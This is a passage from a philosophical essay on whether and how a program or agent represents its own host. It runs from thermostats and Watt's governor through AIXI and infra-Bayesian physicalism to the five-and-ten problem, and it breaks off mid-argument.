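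The move does remove the heat of running the program from the first chip. If the program produced 0.2 of the constant heating of 1, the disturbance on that chip falls to 0.8 and the running total settles at 0.8. The integrator needs no information about which part of the heat came from the program. A program with the number 1 built in would cool the chip by 0.02 degrees too much.

The difference is greater if the program works harder when the chip is hot, for example by checking the sensor more often. If this adds heating of 4x, the integrator still brings the deviation to zero. But if it adds 12x, the extra heat outweighs the chip's natural cooling and the fan's immediate response combined, and the temperature swings further and further from the target. The same program with the same settings would work on the second computer, because its extra heat would go into a different chip. Someone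 therefore has to know how much heat the program generates before choosing the settings. This can be the programmer, and the code then needs to contain only the chosen settings, 9 and 16.

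## A steam governor and robots without maps

The fan program stores numbers, and a programmer can point to the one it uses as the chip's temperature. In the late eighteenth century, a device made of metal arms and balls kept steam engines running at a fairly steady speed without storing any numbers. Since 1995, philosophers have disagreed about whether anything in that device represents the engine. Their dispute is about how little a state can do and still count as a representation.

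### Watt's governor

A steam engine that drives a mill should turn at a constant speed, although the steam pressure varies and the load changes. James Watt solved this problem with a mechanism that windmills already used. The philosopher William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), divides the system into three parts that work on different physical principles:

- **The flywheel** turns at a speed that depends on the steam and the load.
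- **The spindle** is an upright rod that turns in proportion to the flywheel. Two hinged arms hang from it, each with a metal ball at the end, and they swing outwards and upwards as the spindle turns faster.
- **The valve** controls the flow of steam. A mechanical linkage closes it as the arms rise and opens it as they fall.

If the engine runs too fast, the arms rise, less steam gets through, and the engine slows down. If it runs too slowly, the opposite happens.

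At a steady speed, the angle θ between an arm and the vertical depends on the arm's length l, the strength of gravity g, and the spindle's speed s in radians per second:

```
cos θ = g / (l × s²)
```

For arms 25 centimetres long, this gives:

| Spindle's turns per second | Angle of the arms |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 35° |
| 1.2 | 46° |
| 1.3 | 54° |

The governor uses proportional control, so it has the same fault as the simpler fan program. A heavier load needs more steam, more steam needs lower arms, and the arms stay lower only if the engine runs a little slower.

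### Does the arm angle stand for the speed?

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor regulates the engine without representing it. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor, which measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how far to adjust the valve, adjusts it and starts again. Watt's governor does the same job without any of these steps. As Tonneau recounts, van Gelder used this example to suggest that cognition is more like a dynamical system without representations than like a digital computer. A dynamical system, in this sense, is one whose quantities continuously change each other.

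Van Gelder accepted that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so allows a system to behave appropriately towards that thing. Bechtel replied that the arm angle fits this description. A flywheel's speed can't directly move a valve, so Watt added the arms to convert the speed into a position that can. The arm angle carries information about the speed, and the valve mechanism uses that information.

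Van Gelder points out that ordinary explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that the word isn't needed, because anyone who explains that the arms rise with the speed and thereby close the valve has already described one state standing in for another. Van Gelder also notes that correlation alone doesn't make one thing represent another. Bechtel agrees, so he also requires a user.

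Van Gelder also objects that the arms' angle correlates poorly with the spindle's speed, because the arms take time to move. If the spindle suddenly speeds up from 1.1 to 1.2 turns per second, the arms are still at 35° for a moment, although they would settle at 46° at the new speed. But this shows only that the angle can be late or inaccurate. Bechtel cites the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that something can represent even if it never matches its referent. For example, a radiation detector's alarm would stand for a leak even if every alarm it gave was false.

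Van Gelder thought his strongest argument was that the arm angle and the engine's speed determine each other at every moment, a relationship too subtle for the concept of representation to describe. Bechtel sees no reason why a state can't stand in for something it also changes. The fan program supports his view, since its stored temperature controls the fan, which changes the temperature.

Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, thinks this debate gives too much weight to intuitions about simple devices such as the governor. He suggests comparing cognition with an analog computer called the MONIAC, in which water flowing between tanks represents money moving through a national economy. The water levels change continuously and affect each other, like the parts of the governor, but the machine is useful only because the levels represent something.

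The more serious objection to Bechtel is that his standard counts too many things as representations. The float in a toilet cistern rises with the water and closes a valve, so by that standard it would represent the water level. The philosopher William Ramsey has argued that a part that only responds to one thing and causes another is a relay, and that calling it a representation adds nothing to the explanation.

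Suppose the belt between the flywheel and the spindle slips. The spindle slows, the arms fall, the valve opens, and the engine races. Bechtel could say that the arm angle misrepresents the flywheel's speed and that the valve acts on the error. Ramsey could describe the same events without the word "error". Bechtel's description adds that the angle was *supposed* to match the speed, which is a fact about why Watt put the arms there.

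The arm angle therefore meets the working definition of a representation, if a designer's purpose can determine what a state stands for. The representation is very low-level, as Bechtel himself says, and he doesn't consider the governor a particularly interesting case.

### Robots that look again

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, made a similar case with working machines. Most designers of mobile robots at the time divided the work into stages. One part of the program turned sensor readings into a model of the room, another used the model to make a plan, and another carried out the plan. Brooks instead built his robots from layers, each of which connects sensing directly to action. His first such robot, Allen, had three:

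1. **Avoid.** Sonar sensors around the robot detect nearby objects. Each object acts like a force that pushes the robot away, and an object at half the distance pushes four times as hard. The robot moves in the direction of the combined push. A separate reflex stops it if something is directly ahead.
2. **Wander.** Every ten seconds or so, this layer chooses a random direction and adds it to the push from the obstacles.
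3. **Explore.** This layer looks for a distant open space and replaces the random direction with one that leads there. The robot still swerves around obstacles, so the layer uses the turning of the wheels to work out where the robot has actually gone, and corrects its course.

With only the bottom layer, the robot stands in the middle of an empty room until somebody approaches, then moves away. Each layer works without the ones above it, so Brooks could test each one on a real robot before adding the next. He reports that such robots operated without supervision in ordinary offices.

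Brooks concluded that it is better "to use the world as its own model". A robot that relies on a chair's stored position will be wrong once someone moves the chair, an error it would avoid by checking its sonar again.

The design of Herbert, a robot built in the same laboratory to collect empty drink cans, applied this idea to the robot's own body. The part of the program that drove Herbert up to a can sent no message to the part that controlled the arm. Instead, the arm's controller monitored the wheels and extended the arm when they stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert therefore needed no stored record that it had arrived at a can.

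This method has drawbacks. Engineers who tried to make a robot's parts communicate only through the world found that very similar situations could call for different actions, and that even a small change to the vehicle could force them to redesign the whole controller. A robot without a model of its body still depends on facts about that body, and its builders have to account for those facts when they connect and adjust the layers.

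These robots also had representations in Bechtel's sense. Allen's top layer kept a record of how far the robot had gone and used it to correct the course. The record would have been wrong if the wheels had slipped. A later history of the idea, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks's complaint that critics took him to be "advocating absolutely no representation". He objected to a single objective model of the world, in which each object has its own entry that the program keeps up to date, but he allowed each layer to have a partial model of whatever mattered to its task.

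### Absent, abstract and merely possible things

Looking again works only when the robot can sense what it needs to know about. In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that some tasks are "representation-hungry" because the thing that matters has no effect on the sensors a simple mechanism could use. It may be absent, like a can in another room. It may be abstract, like belonging to a particular person, which has no characteristic shape or colour. Or it may be merely possible, like the mess the robot would make if it pushed the table over.

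A robot can sometimes avoid storing anything by leaving marks in the world, such as a token at each door it has tried. This helps only with the past, because an accident that hasn't happened leaves no marks. For merely possible events, it is hard to see how a robot could choose well unless something inside it differed according to what would happen. The designer could build in the right responses to a few such events, but this becomes impractical when there are many.

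Clark and Toribio show where a mechanism like the governor is no longer sufficient, but they don't specify what must replace it. In 1999 Clark and the philosopher Rick Grush proposed a minimal case, based on how people move their arms. Signals from a moving arm need at least 200 to 500 milliseconds to affect the movement, yet people make many apparent corrections within the first 70 milliseconds. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 20 centimetres in 200 milliseconds, so a brain that relied on these signals would be steering by a position the hand had already left.

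Engineers have the same problem in chemical plants, where a sensor may report a change too late for anyone to correct it. They solve it with an *emulator*, a mechanism that uses the last known state of a system and the commands sent since then to predict the feedback before it arrives. Clark and Grush proposed that the brain contains an emulator of the arm. It would receive a copy of each command the brain sends to the muscles, so it could estimate the arm's position during the delay.

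Grush has since extended this idea to imagination. If the brain runs the emulator while holding back the commands to the muscles, the person imagines moving. He explains visual imagery similarly, with an emulator that covers what a person would see as well as how they would move.

The early corrections don't prove that there is an emulator, because muscles are springy and resist some disturbances before any signal reaches the brain. But the example shows what an emulator's state would do. Clark and Grush call their position *minimal robust representationalism*. On this view, a state represents in the strong sense if its role is to stand in for something and it can do so even when the system has lost contact with that thing.

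### Applying the test

The governor fails. If the belt comes off, the arms fall to their lowest position whatever the engine does, so their angle can't stand in for the speed. A simple thermostat fails too. Its metal strip bends as the room warms and switches the heating off. If someone carries the strip into the garden, it responds to the temperature there, and nothing in the thermostat still tracks the temperature of the room.

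A program that predicts the temperature of its own chip can pass. Suppose that heavy work warms the chip by 4°C per second and light work lets it cool by 2°C per second. The sensor reads 70°C and then fails for three seconds:

| Seconds since the last reading | Work in that second | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | heavy | 74°C |
| 2 | heavy | 78°C |
| 3 | light | 76°C |

If the program sets the fan according to the prediction, it is using 76°C in place of a sensor reading. The prediction can be wrong, since the chip may really be at 82°C if dust has blocked the fan. The program can also apply the same rules to a job it hasn't started. If it predicts that five seconds of heavy work would take the chip from 76°C to 96°C, it might postpone the job. If it does, the chip never reaches 96°C, so no sensor could have reported that temperature.

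When the referent is the host, losing "contact" means losing the channel through which the program gets the temperature. The program never loses physical contact with its chip, since it would stop if the chip did. A process can therefore represent its host as switched off, for example by predicting that the battery will run out at six o'clock, but it can't be running at the time the prediction describes.

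The test has no sharp boundary. A digital thermostat that reads its sensor once a minute acts on a stored number between readings, so it too works for a while without contact with the room's temperature. Unlike the program's prediction, the stored number doesn't change as the room does, so it becomes less useful until the next reading. It seems best to treat strong representation as a matter of degree that depends on how long a state can replace its referent and how well it tracks the referent's changes.

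The test would also be too strict as a definition of all representation. Bechtel describes a 1959 study of cells in a frog's eye that fire faster when a small shape moves across their field of view. The frog responds to this firing as it would to a fly, so researchers called the cells bug detectors. Because the firing depends on the shape being in view, it can't stand in for a fly that has gone. But the cells can also fire when the moving shape isn't a fly, and biologists have good reason to call that a mistake. Bechtel thinks more sophisticated representations are probably built on simple ones like these.

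By the weaker standard, even an ordinary fan program represents its host if it uses a sensor reading as the chip's temperature. By the stronger standard, it needs something like the predictions in the table. The good regulator theorem doesn't guarantee that a program meets either standard, because a program can satisfy the theorem by always running the fan at full speed.

### Does computing need representation?

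The fan program computes, and a computational governor would too. If computing always involved representation, both would represent something merely by running. Horsman and colleagues hold that computing does involve representation, because a computation begins and ends with something abstract.

Someone who uses a phone to split a £50 restaurant bill between six friends, for example, starts with the division 50/6 and ends with a number. Horsman and colleagues list four requirements for this:

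- a well-tested theory of how the device behaves
- a way to encode the starting state and decode the final one
- at least one basic physical operation that turns inputs into outputs
- agreement between what the device does and what the abstract calculation would give

Without the well-tested theory, someone pressing the buttons would be experimenting on the phone. Horsman and colleagues also require a user, which they call a "computational entity", though it doesn't have to act intentionally.

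A single circuit shows why encoding seems to matter. Suppose that its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high means 1, the circuit computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If low means 1, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. The voltages are the same in both cases, so physics alone doesn't determine which function the circuit computes.

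Piccinini, who answered Fodor's slogan with the example of a computer that alphabetizes meaningless strings, defines a computer as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate *digits* according to a rule. A digit is a state that the mechanism distinguishes from other states, such as a high voltage. Dewhurst explains that digits and the parts that process them work only by interacting physically. People can interpret digits as representing something, but that interpretation isn't part of what makes them digits.

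Piccinini's view can account for the circuit. The two voltage columns give a complete rule, and the circuit follows it whichever voltage we call 1. AND and OR are two ways of labelling that rule. This seems right as an account of what the machine does, though we still need a labelling to tell whether it computes AND in particular.

Neither view implies that a process must represent its host in order to run. If Horsman and colleagues are right, some entity must do the representing, but it does so by treating the voltages as numbers. That makes the host a means of representing a calculation without making the calculation represent the host. For example, the person splitting the bill learns nothing about the phone's circuits.

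### The rock and the wall

Both accounts assume that there is a fact about which computation a machine carries out. The rock whose temperatures someone labelled 0, 1, 0, 1 threatens this assumption, and in 1988 Putnam turned the trick into a general argument. He assumed that an ordinary object such as a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings are always changing. Anyone can then match its successive states to the steps of any program that takes no input:

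| Moment | State of the rock | State of program P | State of program Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | A | A |
| 2 | r2 | B | B |
| 3 | r3 | A | C |
| 4 | r4 | B | A |

The rock runs P if we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4". It runs Q if we define A as "r1 or r4", B as "r2" and C as "r3". In both cases, the rock's physical states follow one another as the program requires. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He concluded that computation isn't a feature of the physical world and that an observer has to assign it.

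If this were right, a rock would also run the program that predicts its chip's temperature, along with countless programs that give other answers. Whether the rock contained a process about its host would depend entirely on the labels someone chose.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 with a stricter account, of the kind that had already ruled out the warming rock. It requires the match to hold for the program's other possible states too, but the table doesn't show what the rock would have done if it had started in B.

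Chalmers found that this requirement isn't enough. An object that contains a clock and a dial meets it for any program without inputs. The dial setting records the starting state, and the clock passes through a new state at each step, so someone can again label the object's states so that every possible run matches the program.

He therefore added a requirement about parts. The state of a real computer combines many smaller states, each in its own physical place. A two-bit counter, for example, goes through 00, 01, 10 and 11 and then starts again. Its right-hand bit changes at every step, and its left-hand bit changes only when the right-hand bit is 1. An object that runs this program must have a separate part for each bit, and the parts must affect each other in this way whichever of the four combinations they start in. If an engineer changed the right-hand bit from 0 to 1, the left-hand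 bit would have to change at the next step.

A clock and a dial don't have this structure, and a rock is extremely unlikely to have it for a program with thousands of bits. Chalmers accepts that every object runs some very simple program, such as one with a single state that never changes, but this doesn't mean that every object runs every program. His reply answers the objection about the rock without requiring anyone to use or interpret the machine, so it fits well with Piccinini's account. Horsman and colleagues exclude the rock because nobody uses it to find the result of a calculation.

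Chalmers's conditions determine which program a chip is running, but not what the program's numbers stand for. If an engineer moved the temperature-predicting program to a second computer, cabled to the first chip as the fan program's computer was, its stored 76 would still stand for the first chip's temperature. If the engineer then moved the cable to the second computer's own sensor and fan, the number would stand for the temperature of the program's host, even though the program had not changed.

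## An agent that has to find itself in its own model of the world

The program that predicts its chip's temperature doesn't need to represent the chip as its own, because an engineer has already connected it to the right sensor and fan. An agent that builds a model of the world from its own experience may not have anyone to make that connection for it. Its model might include a laptop on a desk, and the agent would still have to work out that it runs on this laptop. Otherwise, it might decide to have the laptop dismantled without predicting that this would stop it from running.

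### AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment, and the environment returns a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI tries to maximize its total reward.

It doesn't know how its environment works, so it considers every program that might be producing the percepts. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^−L, the chance that L coin tosses would spell it out, so short programs count for much more than long ones. The weight falls whenever the program gave a low probability to what happened next. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest value:

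```
value = sum over all programs of (weight × total reward the program predicts)
```

Suppose only two programs fit the percepts so far, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. If the shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pressing a button and the longer one predicts 0, AIXI expects a reward of 8/9 from pressing it.

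Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division between mind and matter. AIXI treats the environment as something it acts on from outside, as Alexei does with his video game. Its rule for choosing actions is fixed, and nothing in the environment can overwrite it.

### Missing from its own hypotheses

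AIXI considers every computable environment, but no program can compute AIXI's own predictions. The proof uses the same trick as CONTRARY. For simplicity, suppose that each percept is one bit and that actions make no difference:

1. Suppose that some program could compute the probability AIXI gives to each next bit.
2. Somebody could then write a program of L bits that runs this calculation at every step and prints whichever bit AIXI considers less likely.
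3. This program is one of AIXI's hypotheses, with a weight of 2^−L. AIXI must therefore give the program's first n bits a probability of at least 2^−L, however large n is.
4. Each of those bits had a probability of at most 1/2, so together they have a probability of at most 2^−n. If n is larger than L, this contradicts step 3.

Strictly, AIXI's hypotheses include some environments that are not computable, as long as a program can approximate their probabilities from below with estimates that never decrease. AIXI is not in this wider class either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that when two AIXI agents meet, each is part of the other's environment, so neither agent's hypotheses include its true environment.

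A less powerful agent has the same problem. An approximation of AIXI that considered only programs that answer within a second would have to run a great many of them, so it would take longer than a second itself and would not be among the programs it considers.

An agent can sometimes do well without the true hypothesis. By the reasoning in step 3, AIXI's predictions are never much worse in the long run than those of any computable predictor. But good predictions don't guarantee good actions. According to *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), all existing proofs that AIXI acts well assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. Without that assumption, an agent's probabilities may swing between wrong hypotheses forever.

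AIXI is uncomputable, but suppose it runs on a computer in a room and can drop an anvil on that computer. Hutter's framework allows the exchange of signals to end, so in some of AIXI's hypotheses the percepts stop when the anvil lands. But in every hypothesis, AIXI's actions come from outside the environment, so none can describe the anvil as destroying whatever chooses those actions. AIXI might learn from smaller accidents that a blow to the camera spoils the picture, but it can't learn from experience what a blow to the processor does, because the blow would stop it from learning anything more.

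Wyeth and Hutter analysed the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. It looks for a single program that explains both its own actions and its percepts. The agent's actions are uncomputable, so such a program may not exist. They therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI can then fail to learn even a simple environment that only repeats each action back to it.

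This failure depends on the agent's probabilities for the next percept adding up to less than 1, which can happen because some programs stop without printing another bit. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1, it eventually learns any deterministic environment in which the exchange never ends. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the damaging actions itself.

In a more radical version by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its world. This puts the agent fully inside the world, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions. Another radical version uses a randomizing device, described in the next case, to put the agent back among its own hypotheses.

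### Emmy's model of the world

Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent, Emmy, is smaller than her world, and no fixed boundary separates her from it. She has to use rough models of things like tables and chairs. She might know the exact laws of physics and the starting state of the universe but still be able to work out only a few of the consequences.

Emmy's model is also part of the world it describes. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that builders are still working on, where the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. No map can be accurate, for the same reason that no prediction of CONTRARY is correct.

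A complete model of Emmy's world would have to include a complete model of Emmy, and Demski and Garrabrant object that an agent can't contain a complete model of itself. They are right about her full physical state, but Kleene's construction lets her obtain her own program text. She can't learn from that text where in the world it is running, or whether it is running at all.

In MIRI's account, AIXI's environment has a slot that the agent fits into, but Emmy's world does not. If she models her world as physicists do, she will find atoms, chips and cameras, but nothing that marks which of them are part of her.

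### Looking for one Turing machine inside another

A proposal on an internet forum turns this search into a comparison between two Turing machines, one for the agent and one for the world model. The agent exists in the model if each of its states has a matching state in the world machine, and the matching states follow one another by the same rules.

Suppose the agent is the machine that writes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, using two states, q1 and q2. If the world machine has two states, w5 and w6, with exactly the same rules between them, then q1 matches w5, q2 matches w6, and the agent is in the model.

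This test is too strict for an embedded agent. It requires the world machine to run the agent in one uninterrupted block, with nothing else in the world moving and nothing able to stop the agent halfway. A weaker test allows the world machine to pass through other states between the agent's steps. For example, the machine could go from w5 to w9, where a cloud moves, and then to w6. Another path from w9 could lead to a state where an anvil lands and the agent never runs again.

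The weaker test still checks for the agent's particular rules, so it would miss a different program that always gives the same answers. Extending the test to all such programs makes it uncomputable, because by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide in general whether a program computes a given function.

A more basic difficulty is that the test searches the world machine's rules, which don't contain the agent. If the world machine simulates physics, its rules are the laws of physics, and the agent's chip is a pattern in the data on the tape, just as the arcade machine is a record in the emulator's memory.

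### What links "I see red" to a physical event

Even an agent that found its chip in the model would still need to connect the model to its own evidence. The model describes particles and fields, while the agent's evidence is something like "I see red" or a list of pixel values. The agent can test the model only if it knows which arrangement of particles counts as seeing red.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent might keep separate what it knows about itself by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a *bridging hypothesis* that connects the first two. The bridging hypothesis might be that a red pixel corresponds to a certain voltage at a certain place on a chip. They aren't sure this is the right structure, and remark that it isn't how they imagine babies learning.

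An agent that prefers short programs penalizes bridging hypotheses. The laws of physics may fit on a page, but a rule that picks out one camera among all the particles in the universe is very long. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in agent foundations, explains the problem in Filan's podcast interview *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The preference for simple hypotheses is supposed to favour simple laws, but every hypothesis that AIXI can use contains such a rule, which she calls "monstrous".

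The length of the bridging rule may matter little for prediction, because the agent has to learn the rule only once. If the rule takes 5,000 bits, then by the bound in step 3 AIXI makes at most 5,000 bits' worth of bad predictions because of it, and a single photograph contains far more data than that. But some learning takes much longer than the length of a hypothesis suggests. An agent that learns nothing until it types the right 20-bit password may need a million attempts.

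Kosoy's example shows a problem that more data can't remove. Somebody throws a towel over the agent's camera, and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that physics is normal until all the pixels are black, and then a constant of nature changes. A physicist would find this absurd, but a program that already computes the pixels needs only a short addition to test whether they are all black. If the addition takes 20 bits, the absurd hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the normal one.

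A millionth is small, but there is a similar hypothesis for every simple pattern of pixels and every simple change to the laws. Nothing the camera recorded before the towel landed counts against any of them. In a description that starts from particles, stating the same exception would require identifying the camera, which would take thousands of bits and make the hypothesis's weight negligible.

Such an agent also cannot use theories about its own origin. Evolution explains why people exist, and we count this in its favour. AIXI's hypotheses start from its first percept and assume that it exists, so none of them can gain support by explaining why it exists.

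### Beliefs about physics and about programs

In late 2021 Kosoy and Alexander Appel published *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory meant to make bridging rules unnecessary. An infra-Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, rather than the single one an ordinary Bayesian agent uses, and chooses the action whose worst expected result across the set is best.

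This helps an agent that can describe only part of its world. Suppose it sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a simple rule, but those on odd days follow a rule too complicated for any of its hypotheses. Kosoy points out that a Bayesian agent that treats the odd days as coin tosses may also fail to learn the rule for the even days. The infra-Bayesian agent can use a set that fixes the rule for the even days and allows anything on the odd ones.

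A hypothesis in this theory jointly describes the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs, which are often linked. For example, someone who starts a long calculation on a laptop doesn't know the answer or what number will appear on the screen, but expects them to be the same.

Kosoy's test for whether the world runs a program is whether the world would be different if the program's output were different. Consider a toy world that consists of one register holding a single bit. There is one program, P, which outputs 0 or 1, and the agent hasn't worked out which. It might hold any of three hypotheses:

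| Hypothesis | Register if P outputs 0 | Register if P outputs 1 | Does the world run P? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Stuck | 0 | 0 | not necessarily |
| Noisy | 1 with probability 0.1 | 1 with probability 0.7 | with probability at least 0.6 |

The figure of 0.6 comes from comparing the two columns for the noisy register. Whatever P outputs, the register has at least a 0.3 chance of holding 0 and at least a 0.1 chance of holding 1. Together these make up 0.4 of the probability, which need not depend on P, while the remaining 0.6 does depend on it.

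The mathematical tool that carries out this test is the *bridge transform*. For each state of the register, it considers sets of possible outputs. The set {0, 1} means that the register leaves P's output open, so the world isn't running P. The set {0} means that the register settles the output as 0, so P is running. A set passes if the hypothesis still allows the same state of the register after someone exchanges P's output for any other output in the set. If P outputs 0 and the register holds 0, the results are:

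| Hypothesis | Set | Combination after the exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired | {0, 1} | P outputs 1, register holds 0 | not allowed, so the set fails |
| Wired | {0} | none to test | passes |
| Stuck | {0, 1} | P outputs 1, register holds 0 | allowed, so the set passes |
| Stuck | {0} | none to test | passes |

In the wired world only {0} passes, so P must be running. In the stuck world both sets pass, so P may or may not be running.

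The sets can also describe cases between running and not running. Suppose the register holds 0 if two programs' outputs agree and 1 if they differ. A 0 determines that the outputs are the same without determining what either output is.

### How the agent finds itself

An agent that knows its own program text can apply the test to itself. Its program takes everything it has observed as input and outputs an action. In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers what would happen if its program raised the left hand when given a red room as input, and what would happen if it raised the right. If the physical world would differ between these two cases, the world runs the agent's program on the input "red room". According to the theory, that is what it means for the agent to see a red room.

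Suppose the register in the toy world records which hand goes up. One hypothesis is that the register follows the program's output for a red room, and another is that it follows the output for a green room. If the green-room hypothesis is true, the program's output for a red room has no effect on the register. The agent can therefore ignore that hypothesis when it chooses its response to red, and it needs no rule about cameras or pixels to do so.

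In this theory, the number of copies of an agent has no meaning. If two registers both followed the program's output, the world would run the program no more than if only one did. Kosoy defends this by asking what would count as a second copy. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but a single computer might calculate every byte twice to guard against errors, and it is hard to say where between these cases one copy becomes two.

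A host could give an agent false memories by running its program on a made-up history, just as it could rewrite a guest's tape. An agent that gave every such run as much weight as its real history could never trust its memory, and so could never learn. Kosoy's agents therefore take responsibility for an action only if the world has also run their program on each earlier stage of the history that led to it.

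### Preferring some programs to others

AIXI's reward is part of its percepts, so its preferences can't depend on anything it doesn't observe. In Kosoy's theory, an agent has preferences about which programs the world runs and what they output. An agent that values paperclips prefers the world to run computations that amount to a physical world with many paperclips in it. A selfish agent prefers the world to run the agent's own program on inputs such as those from a warm bath and good food.

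Such an agent doesn't distinguish a thing from an accurate simulation of it. Kosoy accepts that the agent would have no preference between a quantum world that simulates a classical one and a classical world that simulates a quantum one. The agent can have beliefs about whether its host is made of silicon, but it can't care about this unless the material affects which programs run.

The most disputed part of the theory is its *monotonicity principle*, which requires the agent to be at least as happy whenever more programs run. If the only possible experiences are a red room and a green room, having both must be at least as good as having either one, and having neither must be the worst outcome. The agent can't wish for a program not to run, even one that amounts to a person in pain. People do have such wishes, and many can imagine worlds worse than nothing.

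The principle comes from the table of sets. In the stuck world the set {0} passed the test, and a set with one output always passes if the combination itself is possible. The agent can therefore never be certain that a program isn't running. If it wanted the program not to run, the worst case would be that the program runs whatever the agent does. The agent prepares for the worst case, so this wish would have no effect. Kosoy gives a physical reason for the uncertainty. Any description of the world may leave out finer detail, and that detail might be running programs that the description doesn't show.

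She called the principle the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework and said she didn't understand it well. She and Appel offered several replies. One is that a perfect physicalist would obey the principle, but there was no evolutionary pressure for people to be perfect physicalists. Another is that nobody can be sure what follows death, so a person who seems to prefer death to suffering may be expecting something other than nothing. This second reply isn't very convincing for wishes about other people, because someone who wants a torture victim's pain to stop needn't have any view about what comes after death.

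*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), whose mathematics is also Kosoy's, presents a later version without the principle. It defines a *conservative* bridge transform that starts from the largest sets that pass. In the stuck world, this transform keeps {0, 1} and drops {0}, so the agent can be certain that P isn't running and can prefer that it not run.

The drawback is that learning something can now add a possibility the agent had ruled out. Suppose the agent with the stuck register learns, by pure mathematics, that P outputs 0. The agent can then rule out the output 1, so the largest set that passes is {0}, and P now counts as running although the register hasn't changed.

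Both versions depend in this way on what the agent already knows, since a program whose output is certain always counts as running. In partial defence, Kosoy and Appel suggest that if an agent in the world has learned P's output, then the world contains a record of that output in the agent. This seems reasonable for a fact the agent has worked out, but not for one that a hypothesis merely assumes.

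The theory also lacks results about how well its agents would learn, which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the biggest remaining hole. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to physics, describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative".

### Dependence without a likeness

The agent in Kosoy's theory is connected to its computer by counterfactual dependence, meaning that the computer would have been in a different state if the program's output had been different. The agent needs no stored picture of the computer. In the fan program, the dependence runs the other way, because the number in the program's memory depends on the chip's temperature.

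The agent can still be wrong about this. It may believe that the register is wired to its output when the wire has broken. This belief is about the register because it is the belief that this register would change with the output, but the broken wire makes it false.

This also gives Putnam's guest a way to refer to its host. If the guest knows its own text, it can think about whatever would be different if that text gave a different output, without knowing what that thing is made of. It still can't tell a fast host from a slow one this way.

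Dependence is a much weaker condition than carrying out a process step by step. In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the multiplication 7 × 9 counts as running if someone works it out on a calculator or arranges 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. Two machines that reach the same output by different steps run the same program in this sense. The test still excludes a rock with suitable labels, because relabelling its temperatures doesn't make them depend on a program's output.

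The test also doesn't separate the host from everything the host affects. If the register switches on a lamp, a different output would also change the lamp and the shadows on the wall. The agent can conclude that the world runs its program, but not that the chip runs it and the lamp doesn't. To find the chip, it could start a heavy calculation and see which chip in the room warms up.

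## An agent that reasons about its own choice

An agent that has found its own program in its model of the world still has to choose an action, and the model now includes that choice. If the agent can work out from its program what it will do, it is hard to say what considering another action would mean. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this difficulty with the *five-and-ten problem*, in which an agent that knows its own program and cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill.

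A person choosing between $5 and $10 can easily compare the two even if they already know they will take the $10. They might think they would have to be blind to take the $5, but they would still judge it to be worse. Programs can have more trouble. A common way to evaluate an action is to calculate the probability of each result given that action, which means dividing by the probability of the action. An agent that is certain it will take the $10 gives taking the $5 a probability of 0, so it has to divide 0 by 0. An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can mistakenly take the $5.

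### A proof that makes itself true

```
program AGENT:
    search all proofs up to a fixed length for one that shows
        "if AGENT takes the $5, the payoff is x, and
         if AGENT takes the $10, the payoff is y",
        where x is larger than y
    if the search finds one: take the $5
    else: take the $10

program WORLD:
    if AGENT takes the $5: the payoff is 5
    if AGENT takes the $10: the payoff is 10
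```

The numbers x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10, and Kleene's construction lets the two programs refer to each other's text. Since the $10 bill is worth more, one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, because it finds a proof of this sentence, P:

*If AGENT takes the $5, the payoff is 5, and if AGENT takes the $10, the payoff is 0.*

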